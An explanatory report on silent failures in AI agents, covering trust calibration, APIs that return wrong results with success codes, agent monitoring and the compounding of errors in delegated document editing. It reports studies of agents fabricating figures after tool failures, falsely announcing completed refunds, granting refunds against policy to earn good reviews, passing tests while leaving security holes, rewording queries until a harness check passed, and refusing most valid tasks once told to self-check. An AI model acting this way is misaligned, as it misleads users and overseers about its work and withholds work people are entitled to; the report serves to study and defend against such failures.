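# Silent small failures, unexplained behaviour and the loss of trust in autonomous systems

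## The claim, and what "silent failure", "trust" and "explanation" mean

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Companies use such systems to reorder stock, answer customers, repair software and run scheduled jobs. A silent failure is a wrong result or action where no error signal reaches anyone who could act on it. The system keeps running, its status reports look normal, and the mistake remains until somebody notices its consequences.

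An article by Barbara Booth for the American broadcaster CNBC spread the phrase "silent failure at scale" in March 2026 with two examples. In one, a drinks maker's system did not recognise the company's products in their holiday labels and ordered thousands of surplus cans. In the other, a customer-service agent kept granting refunds against company policy because refunds brought good reviews. Both are brief anecdotes about unnamed companies, so they illustrate the claim but are weak evidence for it.

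*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that store memories of past cases, includes a scenario similar to the refund pattern, in which an agent that has given full refunds for lost parcels starts giving them to customers who signed for their goods. It also includes the opposite error, in which an agent turns forum posts about customers who exploit returns into a rigid rule of refusal. The scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often such errors happen in real shops.

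### Five links

Spelled out, the claim behind the phrase is a chain:

1. An error raises no alarm.
2. Errors add up.
3. Occasional checks miss them.
4. When they come to light, nobody can explain them.
5. Trust in the system falls.

Each link in the chain can fail separately, and the following sections test them in turn. The two examples fit some links better than others. Both show errors piling up unnoticed, but a cause is given for each, the labels in one case and the reviews in the other. If those accounts are right, somebody could explain what happened.

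*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026) states the first half of the chain in its strongest form, claiming that no silent failure is instant. It describes the observable error as a sum, δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ, of deviations each too small to set off any guard, while the failing component reports itself as operational throughout. The sum grows only if the deviations mostly go in the same direction. If an ordering system buys ten cans too many on Monday and ten too few on Tuesday, the errors cancel out. Some silent failures are instant, however. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong queries to public research databases, and single requests returned counts up to 691 times too large with no warning.

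Sources also disagree about where the problem lies. Sandle (2026), in *Autonomous AI creates a new enterprise risk*, holds that companies know that something went wrong but cannot say how, where or why, so their problem is attribution rather than detection. That is hard to reconcile with a chain that begins with errors nobody notices, unless the chain applies to the period before discovery and Sandle's account to the period after. The difference affects what a company should buy, because better tools for explaining known failures will not by themselves find unknown ones.

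### What an agent is

The agent in the refund story is an autonomous system built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language model alone can only produce text. In *Better customer service with AI agents*, a page from the technology company IBM, Hayes and Downie describe an agent as a system that performs tasks on someone's behalf "by designing its workflow and utilizing available tools". A tool is a function that other software offers, usually through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another.

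The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, connects the two. It gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, the harness runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or a final answer. A stored record of these steps is called a trace. "Autonomous system" is the wider term because it also covers systems without a language model, and the drinks maker's ordering system may have had no language model.

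A test environment from *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows how a refund passes through this loop. The agent has seven tools and a customer with an order worth between 24 and 480 euros. It is instructed to verify the customer's identity, check the refund policy, confirm eligibility, and then either issue the refund or escalate the case. Eligibility depends on four tests, applied in a fixed order: whether the order has already had a refund, whether the item is non-refundable, whether the refund window of 14, 30 or 60 days has closed, and whether the identity fails to match. The tool that issues the refund checks only that the order exists and has not been refunded, and that the amount is positive and within the order total. It will therefore pay a refund on day 45 of a 30-day window if the agent requests one. The rest of the policy constrains the agent only through the text the model reads.

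### Silent failures, crashes and visible wrong answers

The main distinction between failures is who detects them, and software engineers drew it before language-model agents existed. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) used it to sort failures reported by users of desktop and web applications.

| Failure | Software detects it | User notices it | Example |
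|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled | Yes | Yes | A window warns that the program must close for lack of memory |
| Unhandled | No | Yes | The program crashes |
| Silent | No | No | A flight simulator reproduces flight conditions imprecisely |
| Self-healed | Yes | No | A system with spare components masks the loss of one |

Under this scheme, a crash is bad engineering, but it makes the fault easier to find. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the services that run language models, draws the same distinction from the operator's side. Standard monitoring detects loud failures, such as server errors, crashed processes and timeouts, and alerts the engineer on duty. Silent failures return status code 200, the web's standard code for success, and pass every health check while getting the task wrong. *FailureAtlas* adds that silent failures are scarce in issue trackers and incident reviews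 because most companies lack the means to detect them. The same bias affects any study based on bug reports, including the one by Gazzola and colleagues, because people can only report failures they notice.

Silent failures are hard to separate from visible wrong answers, because whether a failure is silent depends partly on who sees the output. If a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the system reports no error, but the reader may well know the answer is wrong. Dip and colleagues describe an error that is harder to notice. An agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions, but the catalogue's documentation has the name of one filter slightly wrong. The API drops that filter, counts every sample that meets the other condition, and returns the wrong number in a well-formed reply with status 200. A reader who sees "412" has nothing to compare it with, though a curator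 who knew that the collection held only fifty such samples would spot the error at once. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research APIs silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake, by dropping a filter or cutting a list short.

Whether a failure is silent also depends on whether its error signal reaches a person. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs, and counted a failure as silent if its error signal never reached a human in a form they could act on. In one incident, a component could not find a file it needed and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log entry. The table above has no row for this case, in which the software detected the problem, the user did not, and the system did not recover. Wu's broader definition is more useful for autonomous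 systems because they produce a great many log lines. Wu also reports that about 70% of the silent failures ended when a person reading the system's output noticed something wrong, so many silent failures eventually show up as visible wrong answers. The figure comes from one system and from its own operator's classification.

Whether a failure counts as silent also depends on which checks are in place. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had agents write and repair code with security flaws. They called a failure explicit if the new code did not parse or failed its functional tests, and potentially silent if it parsed and passed the tests but a later security check flagged it. One task involved a program that passed outside input to the operating system's command line. The agent added a length limit and renamed some variables but left the dangerous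 call in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless input. Manual review confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents, though the definition holds up better. If the project had run the security check alongside its ordinary tests, the same bad repair would have failed visibly.

"Silent failure" can be confused with the safety engineering term "fail-silent". *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) describes a fail-silent component as one that gives no output after a failure. Engineers often want that property. The drinks maker, for example, would have been better off if its ordering system had stopped ordering when it failed.

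### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions are necessary, because someone who can verify every result without effort, or who loses nothing when a result is wrong, does not need trust.

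Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or leaving the system to act. Lee and See separate trust from reliance with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A company may keep running a refund agent it no longer trusts because it has let its refund staff go. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of either trust or distrust.

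Trustworthiness, in contrast, belongs to the system. Lee and See's diagram puts it on the same axis as the automation's capability, which slightly oversimplifies it. The refund agent was very capable at earning good reviews, but that goal did not match the company's. Elsewhere in the review, Lee and See allow for this by counting a system's purpose among the grounds for trusting it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. People tend to overuse a system they trust too much and underuse one they trust too little, which the literature calls misuse and disuse. Lee and See give cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and gave up their benefits.

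Trusting an agent too much or too little can cost money, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refund requests a week and gets 950 right. Each wrong refund costs the company €40, and a human check costs €1 and always catches the error. Checking every request costs €1,000 a week, while checking none costs 50 × €40 = €2,000. A manager who believes the agent is right 99% of the time expects only ten errors, costing €400, and so stops checking. This overtrust costs the company an extra €1,000 a week. Now suppose the agent improves until it is right 99% of the time, but the manager still believes it is right 95% of the time and keeps checking every request. The checks cost €1,000 a week when the unchecked errors would cost €400, so distrust wastes €600 a week.

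Knowing a system's average accuracy is not always enough to decide what to check. Trust can also track the separate parts of what a system does, a quality Lee and See call functional specificity. Suppose that 45 of the earlier agent's 50 errors fall among 100 requests about opened goods, and only five among the other 900. Checking just the opened goods costs €100 and the five remaining errors cost €200, for a total of €300. A manager who knew only that the agent was right 95% of the time would have checked everything and paid more than three times as much.

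The example simplifies trust by treating it as a believed success rate, when an attitude is more than an estimate, but it shows how silent failures affect calibration. If only ten of the 50 weekly errors are ever discovered, even a careful manager will conclude that the agent is right 99% of the time, which is overtrust. When the other 40 errors surface, the manager's trust should fall, and a drop from 99% to 95% would be a correction. A loss of trust does damage when trust falls below what the agent's success rate justifies, or when the loss spreads to systems that did not make the errors.

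### Three questions an explanation may answer

People who demand an explanation after a failure may want to know what the system did, what caused it to do that, or whether the action was justified. They often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A complete trace can show which requests the refund agent approved, for how much, and after which tool calls, but not why it approved them. In the story, good reviews drove the refunds. A trace in which reviews follow refunds would fit that account, but it would also fit an agent that misread the refund window and happened to please its customers. To distinguish the two, an engineer could rerun the same requests with the reviews removed from the agent's input. If the improper refunds stop, the reviews mattered. If they continue, the cause may lie elsewhere, or the reviews may already have shaped the model in training,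 which this experiment would not detect. The engineer could also ask the agent for its reasons, but the answer would be a faithful explanation only if it named the factors that produced the behaviour.

Justification needs a standard from outside the system, in this case the refund policy, and an action can be unjustified even when its result is correct. In 50 of the runs in *trajectory-judge*, the agent skips a check that it should make before acting. In the 25 that involve a full-price refund, the fault is silent because the customer still gets the right amount. In the 25 with a restocking fee, the same omission makes the outcome wrong.

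Lee and See offer a partial parallel. They describe three kinds of information that support trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose is narrower than justification, since a company can use an ordering system exactly as its designers intended and still end up with cans that nobody needs. Lee and See also observe that people reason from one kind of information to another, and that a record of good performance leads them to infer a sound process. Months of apparently correct refunds can lead people to infer this, but if there were silent failures in those months, the record is wrong.

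## Why these failures raise no alarm

An error can go unnoticed at four points between an agent's request to a tool and the report that reaches a person. The tool can return a well-formed but wrong result. The agent can accept that result, and can then write fluent text that hides whatever is missing. The monitoring software can record the job as finished without checking its output.

### The tool returns a wrong result in the right format

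Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four nearly identical requests to a commercial people-search service. The service requires the code "vp" for vice presidents and a comma in company-size ranges. A correct request for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people. The same request with "vice_president" returned zero. With a hyphen instead of the comma, it returned 160,884 people, the same number as a request with no size range, so the service had ignored the malformed range. All four replies had status 200 and no error field.

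Whether a bad request returns an error or fails silently depends largely on how the provider publishes its rules. Many APIs come with a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs they accept. If the schema lists the permitted values, software can reject a bad one before the request runs, but it can't enforce a list that appears only in written documentation. Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors and set aside those the services interpreted correctly. All 111 bad requests covered by a rule in the schema returned an error, but 44 of the 61 covered only by written documentation failed silently. In a separate count of 721,320 parameters (input fields) in public API descriptions, only 15.2% had any rule that software could check.

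Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose gateway carried the requests, and that gateway's validator raised 110 of the 111 honest errors. The experiment therefore shows what a validator can catch when it has the rules, but it gives little evidence of how carefully the vendors themselves check requests.

The 15 public research APIs that Dip and colleagues tested had three kinds of silent fault:

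- Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records when 4,225 matched.
- Three ignored a mistyped value, such as a bad date, in a correctly named filter.
- Six of the 14 that they could test cut a page of results short when the request asked for more records than the limit allowed.

Five of the APIs rejected the misnamed filter with an error, so an honest reply is clearly feasible.

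### The agent accepts the result

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how agents respond when a tool call fails. In a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, the researchers broke one tool call at a known point in each of 30 tasks and compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones. Across 2,100 runs with four agents, 17.3% ended in a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. In 78.1% of the runs with denied access, the agent failed honestly. In one example of partial data, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

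Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact and bases its answer on that data. Their results count against the rival explanation that agents invent answers after many failed attempts. Agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or never. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents retry more when a fault is obvious. A better test kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only the content of the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 16.0% when they received an explicit refusal.

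### The agent writes over the gap

A model can also hide the fact that it never received the data it needed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool that always returned something unusable, such as a blanked-out account balance. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply couldn't support or gave a false excuse for withholding one. Under a typical operator's prompt, 45.3% of responses were dishonest when the tool's reply had the status "ok" but a blanked-out value, compared with none when the status was "error". The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, which are software packages for building agents, and found that none tells the model what to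 do when a tool fails.

The two experiments seem to disagree about incomplete data. Kaynar and colleagues found it to be the most dangerous fault, but in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, only 3.5% of responses to it were dishonest. The results probably differ because the two teams removed different parts of the data. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the gap was obvious. Kaynar and colleagues removed some of the rows, and the remaining rows still added up to a plausible total.

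An empty result can also mislead. Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary search tasks, and 94 runs ended with zero rows because the service did not recognise a term. The model tried another value in 11 of those runs but never recovered a result. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such records existed, though it often hedged. In 12%, it made up a figure. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number from its training rather than from the tool.

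### The monitor checks that the job finished

An agent's final report of success is poor evidence that the task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows this with agents that announced refunds that were not in the database. Most monitoring checks that a job ran, returned a success code and passed its tests, but not whether the intended change was made.

Wu's study of a personal assistant follows such failures in daily use. The assistant runs on a single Mac, sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord, and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest. Wu protects it with 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system's setup with written rules. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in the spring of 2026 and sorted them into five classes by cause. The failures were silent for 13 hours to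 60 days, and the automated indicators stayed green throughout.

| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | 1 | Correct code runs on a system that behaves differently from the developer's | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | The code expects a format or file layout that does not hold in practice | A model left out one line, every later field shifted, and users received a separator as a title |
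| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A layer of software drops the error or strips out its cause | A used-up quota reached Wu only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | The system turns an error or unlabelled material into a confident false statement | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
| Missed step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Somebody omits a setup step, or a diagnostic tool fails without showing it | Wu built and tested a daily job but never added it to the schedule |

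Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous class and calls it "fail-plausible", because the user receives a convincing substitute for the missing result. In the clearest case, a malformed character in text from the web broke a request to a model and produced an error message. A logging function wrote the message to the output channel that the next program read as data. The cache filled with error messages, and a second model, asked to find themes in it, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel. Wu presents the class as specific to systems built on language models, but one of its four incidents fits poorly, because the model call had failed and an ordinary fallback program presented leftover headings as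 a finished weekly review.

The longest unnoticed failure was in a backup to an external disk, which failed for 60 days because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. The same restriction blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Similarly, 67 of the governance checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

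People caught roughly 70% of the cases by noticing something odd in the output, such as a shallow digest or a missing message. Wu also examined whether the checks already in place could have caught the first 15 incidents. They could not have fully caught any, but could have given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would block a repeat of 13. In this system, automated checks were good at stopping known failures from recurring but poor at finding new ones.

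Wu built and runs the only system studied. Wu classified its incidents with help from Claude, an AI model that also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. No independent reviewer checked the classifications. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Unit tests caught almost none of the incidents, partly because a failure that the tests caught never became a silent incident. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are not included.

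Bai and colleagues also found that agents that write code can pass tests without doing the work correctly. They gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks. In the resulting 1,030 runs, a security scanner or a risk score flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed their tests, and manual review confirmed a weakness in 170 of them. In 39 of those 170, the agent had attempted a defence but left a plausible way around it.

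In 48.2% of the 170 confirmed cases, the agent left out a defence that the task required, usually by keeping a dangerous function call already in the code. In 30.6% it introduced a new weakness, such as a password written directly into the program. In the remaining 21.2% it added a defence that an attacker could bypass. Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the cases as critical.

Several of the frameworks had a separate reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the weakness. In one task the planning agent didn't restrict file paths to a safe folder, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result because the program worked. The 170 cases wouldn't include weaknesses that a reviewer caught and fixed, so the study can't show how often review succeeds. The cases also don't give a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to cover different kinds of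 failure.

### What agents do with a warning

To test whether a warning helps agents notice silent errors, Dip and colleagues inserted faults into a catalogue of 400 invented records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a number, so nothing in the reply could reveal a fault.

The harness can still detect the fault by running further queries. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. A working API returns counts of 90 and 30, which add up to 120. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 120 for each group, for a total of 240. This mismatch shows that the API did not apply the query as written, though it may not reveal the right number.

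The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when the catalogue was faulty. The open models are seven systems that anyone can download, and the other three are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| What the harness did | Open models, mean (range) | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 (32–87) | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warned the agent | 70.1 (19–87) | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warned, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2 (0–59) | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
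| Withheld the number | 1.7 (0–4) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The warning alone barely helped the open models, although their output reflected it. The models' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. With an earlier version of the check, agents still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of the runs where they received a warning. When a separate judge model flagged the result, they still reported it in 77.4% of runs.

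Among agents that received a warning, permission to answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. This suggests that many agents gave a number because they treated a number as required. Without a warning, permission had almost no effect, and the rate of wrong answers was still 73.3%. With both, some open models stopped giving wrong answers, while one was still wrong 59% of the time.

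Enforcement worked across models because the models no longer made the decision. The harness removed the suspect number and refused any final count that had not passed the check. Both steps mattered. In a variant that left the number visible, some agents kept rewording the query until one version passed, then reported that count, and wrong answers reached 24.8% for one open model. Enforcement also needs evidence. When the harness blocked results based on the verdict of a judge that had not seen the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong.

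Telling the GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves also reduced wrong answers to 4.5%. But their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most of them.

### Making failures visible, and what it costs

Errors are easiest to expose in the tool itself. When a service's documentation gave only one example of a valid department name, the models that Li and colleagues tested chose an invalid name in all 88 attempts. With the full list in the schema, they did so in none of 89. However, an incomplete list would block legitimate requests. For example, one car-sales service documents its categories as "used or new" but also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. A schema copied from that description would reject the code.

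A harness can also reject any parameter missing from the API's published list. Dip and colleagues tried this on nine live APIs, using documentation with one wrong filter name. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.0%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent received an error it could act on. The check did not help when the documentation gave the right parameter name but the wrong date format.

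Withholding a number prevents wrong answers without supplying right ones. On the faulty catalogue, correct answers from the open models fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and most runs ended with "cannot be determined". If a quarter of calls were faulty, the system with the check would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without the check, it would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. On faulty calls, withholding is better overall if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one. That holds for the faults the check was designed to find. On six new types of fault, 24.5% of answers were wrong, compared with 61.1% without the check. On fault-free tasks, accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

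Automatic repair, in which the harness computes the count another way, produces more correct answers but can hide the failure again. On the same six new faults, it returned 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

Changing the prompt takes less work than building checks. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Every tool reply in their test was a failure, so the test could not measure how often the instruction makes a model reject good data. Such prompts also depend on the model detecting the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not fall when the data was incomplete.

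Kaynar and colleagues supervised agents with a second, stronger model and code that compares the final answer with what the tools returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The supervisor made an average of 6.4 additional model calls per run, and one of the four agents gave fewer correct answers with it than without it. It helped little with incomplete data, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. An early version that relied on the model's judgement alone was much worse. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones.

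Other checks pass the decision to a person, who then spends time on false alarms. Advani trained a simple text classifier to find customer-service runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. It flagged 10% of runs and caught 72% of the false claims, but half of its flags were wrong. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human reviewers dismissed 82 of the 252 cases that the security checks had flagged, or about a third.

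Wu spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, and tests each new check by breaking the system on purpose to see whether the check reacts. Each check is also more software that can fail. A program Wu built to keep the schedule in line with the list of registered jobs repeatedly added duplicate entries, until Wu stopped it from making changes during audits.

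## How small errors add up when nobody checks

An error that raises no alarm stays in place while the system keeps working. How much damage follows depends on whether errors are independent of each other, later steps build on an earlier mistake, or a mistake changes the system's goal.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

Suppose each step of a job goes wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance that all n steps go right is then (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 100, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will make at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of its hundred-step jobs. To finish 90% of those jobs without a mistake, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

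The formula gives the chance that a run has no errors, but it doesn't measure how much damage errors do. If the 100 steps are separate refund decisions, the expected number of wrong refunds is one, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If the steps are stages of a single calculation, one mistake can make the whole result wrong.

Assuming independence also hides differences between jobs. Suppose the agent makes no errors on the easier half of its jobs and makes an error on 2% of steps in the harder half. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of hundred-step jobs now finish without an error, because the errors cluster in the hard ones. The formula also treats a run as spoiled even if the agent later notices the mistake and fixes it.

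*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula fits language models only loosely. Each step depends on the text the model has already produced, so the steps are not independent, and the error rate sometimes falls as the text gets longer.

An agent that reads back its earlier work can also be misled by it. In the sales example from the previous section, an agent added up half the rows of a table as if they were the whole table. If it then builds a forecast on that total, every later figure will be wrong even if the rest of the arithmetic is correct. An early mistake can also make new ones more likely, because a model tends to make more errors when its input contains its own past ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In tests, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, worked for longer before failing when it saw only its most recent turns. That remedy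 works only when a step does not depend on much earlier ones. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

Feedback may be the worst of the three because the errors can multiply. In the refund anecdote, each improper refund brought a good review, and the good reviews encouraged more improper refunds. Suppose an agent grants 20 improper refunds in its first week and the reviews raise that number by 10% a week. It would grant 52 a week after ten weeks and 238 after half a year. If the errors were independent, it would still grant about 20 a week.

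There is little evidence of how often this happens. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes the closest research case, work by Zhang and colleagues on "library drift". In library drift, agents keep adding to a library of reusable skills until they start retrieving the wrong ones, with no error signal. Their past output affects their later choices, but it changes their methods more than their goals.

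### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Far better measurements exist for errors that later steps build on. They come from a test of delegated work, in which a person hands an AI system a long series of steps and checks little in between. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 language models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments, equivalent to roughly 1,500 to 3,750 English words), five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks do not need.

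Measuring the damage from an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and paying experts to write one is expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided the need for one by pairing every edit with an instruction that reverses it. In one environment, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions.

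For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the meaningful parts of the document and scores, from 0 to 100, how much of the original survives. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

The table shows average scores for six of the models. The last column shows what simple compounding predicts, which is the share that survived the first round trip, raised to the tenth power.

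| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Predicted after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 0.1 |

On average, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content, and the full set of 19 lost about half. Short tests predicted the results of longer ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after one round trip but were almost 16 points apart after ten.

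A model could score well on this test by leaving the document unchanged. To see whether that happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps, and it classified 93.8% as fully or partly attempted. About one step in six was only partly attempted. A half-finished edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. In the lowest-scoring round trips, 8% of steps were impossible because earlier errors had destroyed the material the instruction referred to.

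Each edit ran in a new session, so a model never saw its earlier conversations, and errors could carry over only through the document. The test therefore largely leaves out self-conditioning. An agent that made all 20 edits in one session might do worse, or it might do better if it remembered the original document.

### Size, tools and time

Longer documents were damaged more, and the gap widened with repeated interactions. In a separate test of GPT 5.4 in five domains, documents of 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after two interactions and documents of 10,000 tokens scored 90.1, a gap of about 7 points. After 20 interactions the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, a gap of more than 31 points. Irrelevant files also did more harm as interactions accumulated. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten.

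When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness that let them read files, write files and run code, the models' final scores fell by an average of six points. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The models mostly rewrote whole files instead of changing single lines with a search-and-replace command.

The damage continued in a longer run, where GPT 5.4 fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100, although the loss slowed.

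Python was the main exception, where 17 of the 19 models finished with essentially no loss. One likely reason is that developers can automatically check whether code works and reward a model during training when it does. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured documents than on ordinary prose. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a final score of at least 98, the researchers' standard for readiness, in only 11 of the 52 domains. Results were much worse for image editing, where the best of nine models scored about 30 after 20 interactions.

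Better models also made errors that were harder to spot. In the weakest models, 70% or more of the damage was missing content, which a user might notice because the document shrinks. For the two Claude 4.6 models, missing content made up only 22–27% of the damage, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong.

A language model was a poor judge of this damage, even when it had the original to compare. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well pairs of documents matched in meaning. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from the purpose-built programs (1 is perfect agreement). For pairs of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.47. Language-model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

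### Why simple compounding predicts too much damage

GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% of the content after ten round trips. If it had kept 94.3% of the remaining content on every round trip, as it did on the first, it would have ended with about 56% (0.943^10). All 19 models kept more than they would have at a constant rate of loss, and the gap widens over longer runs. At a constant rate, about 5% would survive 50 round trips, but GPT 5.4 still scored 58.7. Its loss per round trip shrank from 5.7% on the first to less than 1% on the tenth.

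Averaging over different kinds of documents can produce the same slowdown even if the model has not become more accurate. Suppose 65% of documents are robust and lose nothing, while the other 35% are fragile and lose 16.3% of their remaining content on each round trip. The average score is 94.3 after one round trip, 79.4 after five and 70.9 after ten, very close to GPT 5.4's real results. The average falls more slowly over time because the fragile documents lose most of their content early and have little left to lose, while the robust ones lose nothing.

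If a document keeps the same fraction of its content at each of ten steps, what is left at the end is the tenth power of that fraction. When the fraction varies between documents, the average of these tenth powers is larger than the tenth power of the average fraction. A company that calculates its losses from the average error rate will therefore overestimate its average loss, and may miss that a minority of its documents are being ruined.

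The two groups are invented, and the close fit does not prove that this is what happened. Repetition could also have caused some of the slowdown, because most environments had fewer than ten editing tasks and the later round trips reused earlier ones. When Laban and colleagues repeated one edit ten times, GPT 5.4 finished with 87.1, compared with 66.9 when they rotated through different edits. They expect that ten different edits would have done more damage.

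### Many small cuts or a few deep ones

A smooth average can also hide sudden drops in individual documents. Laban and colleagues found that a typical document came through several round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss, 86% of the loss for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and more than 95% for some weaker models. The better models had fewer of these drops, and had them later. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had included at least one, compared with 96% of GPT 4o's.

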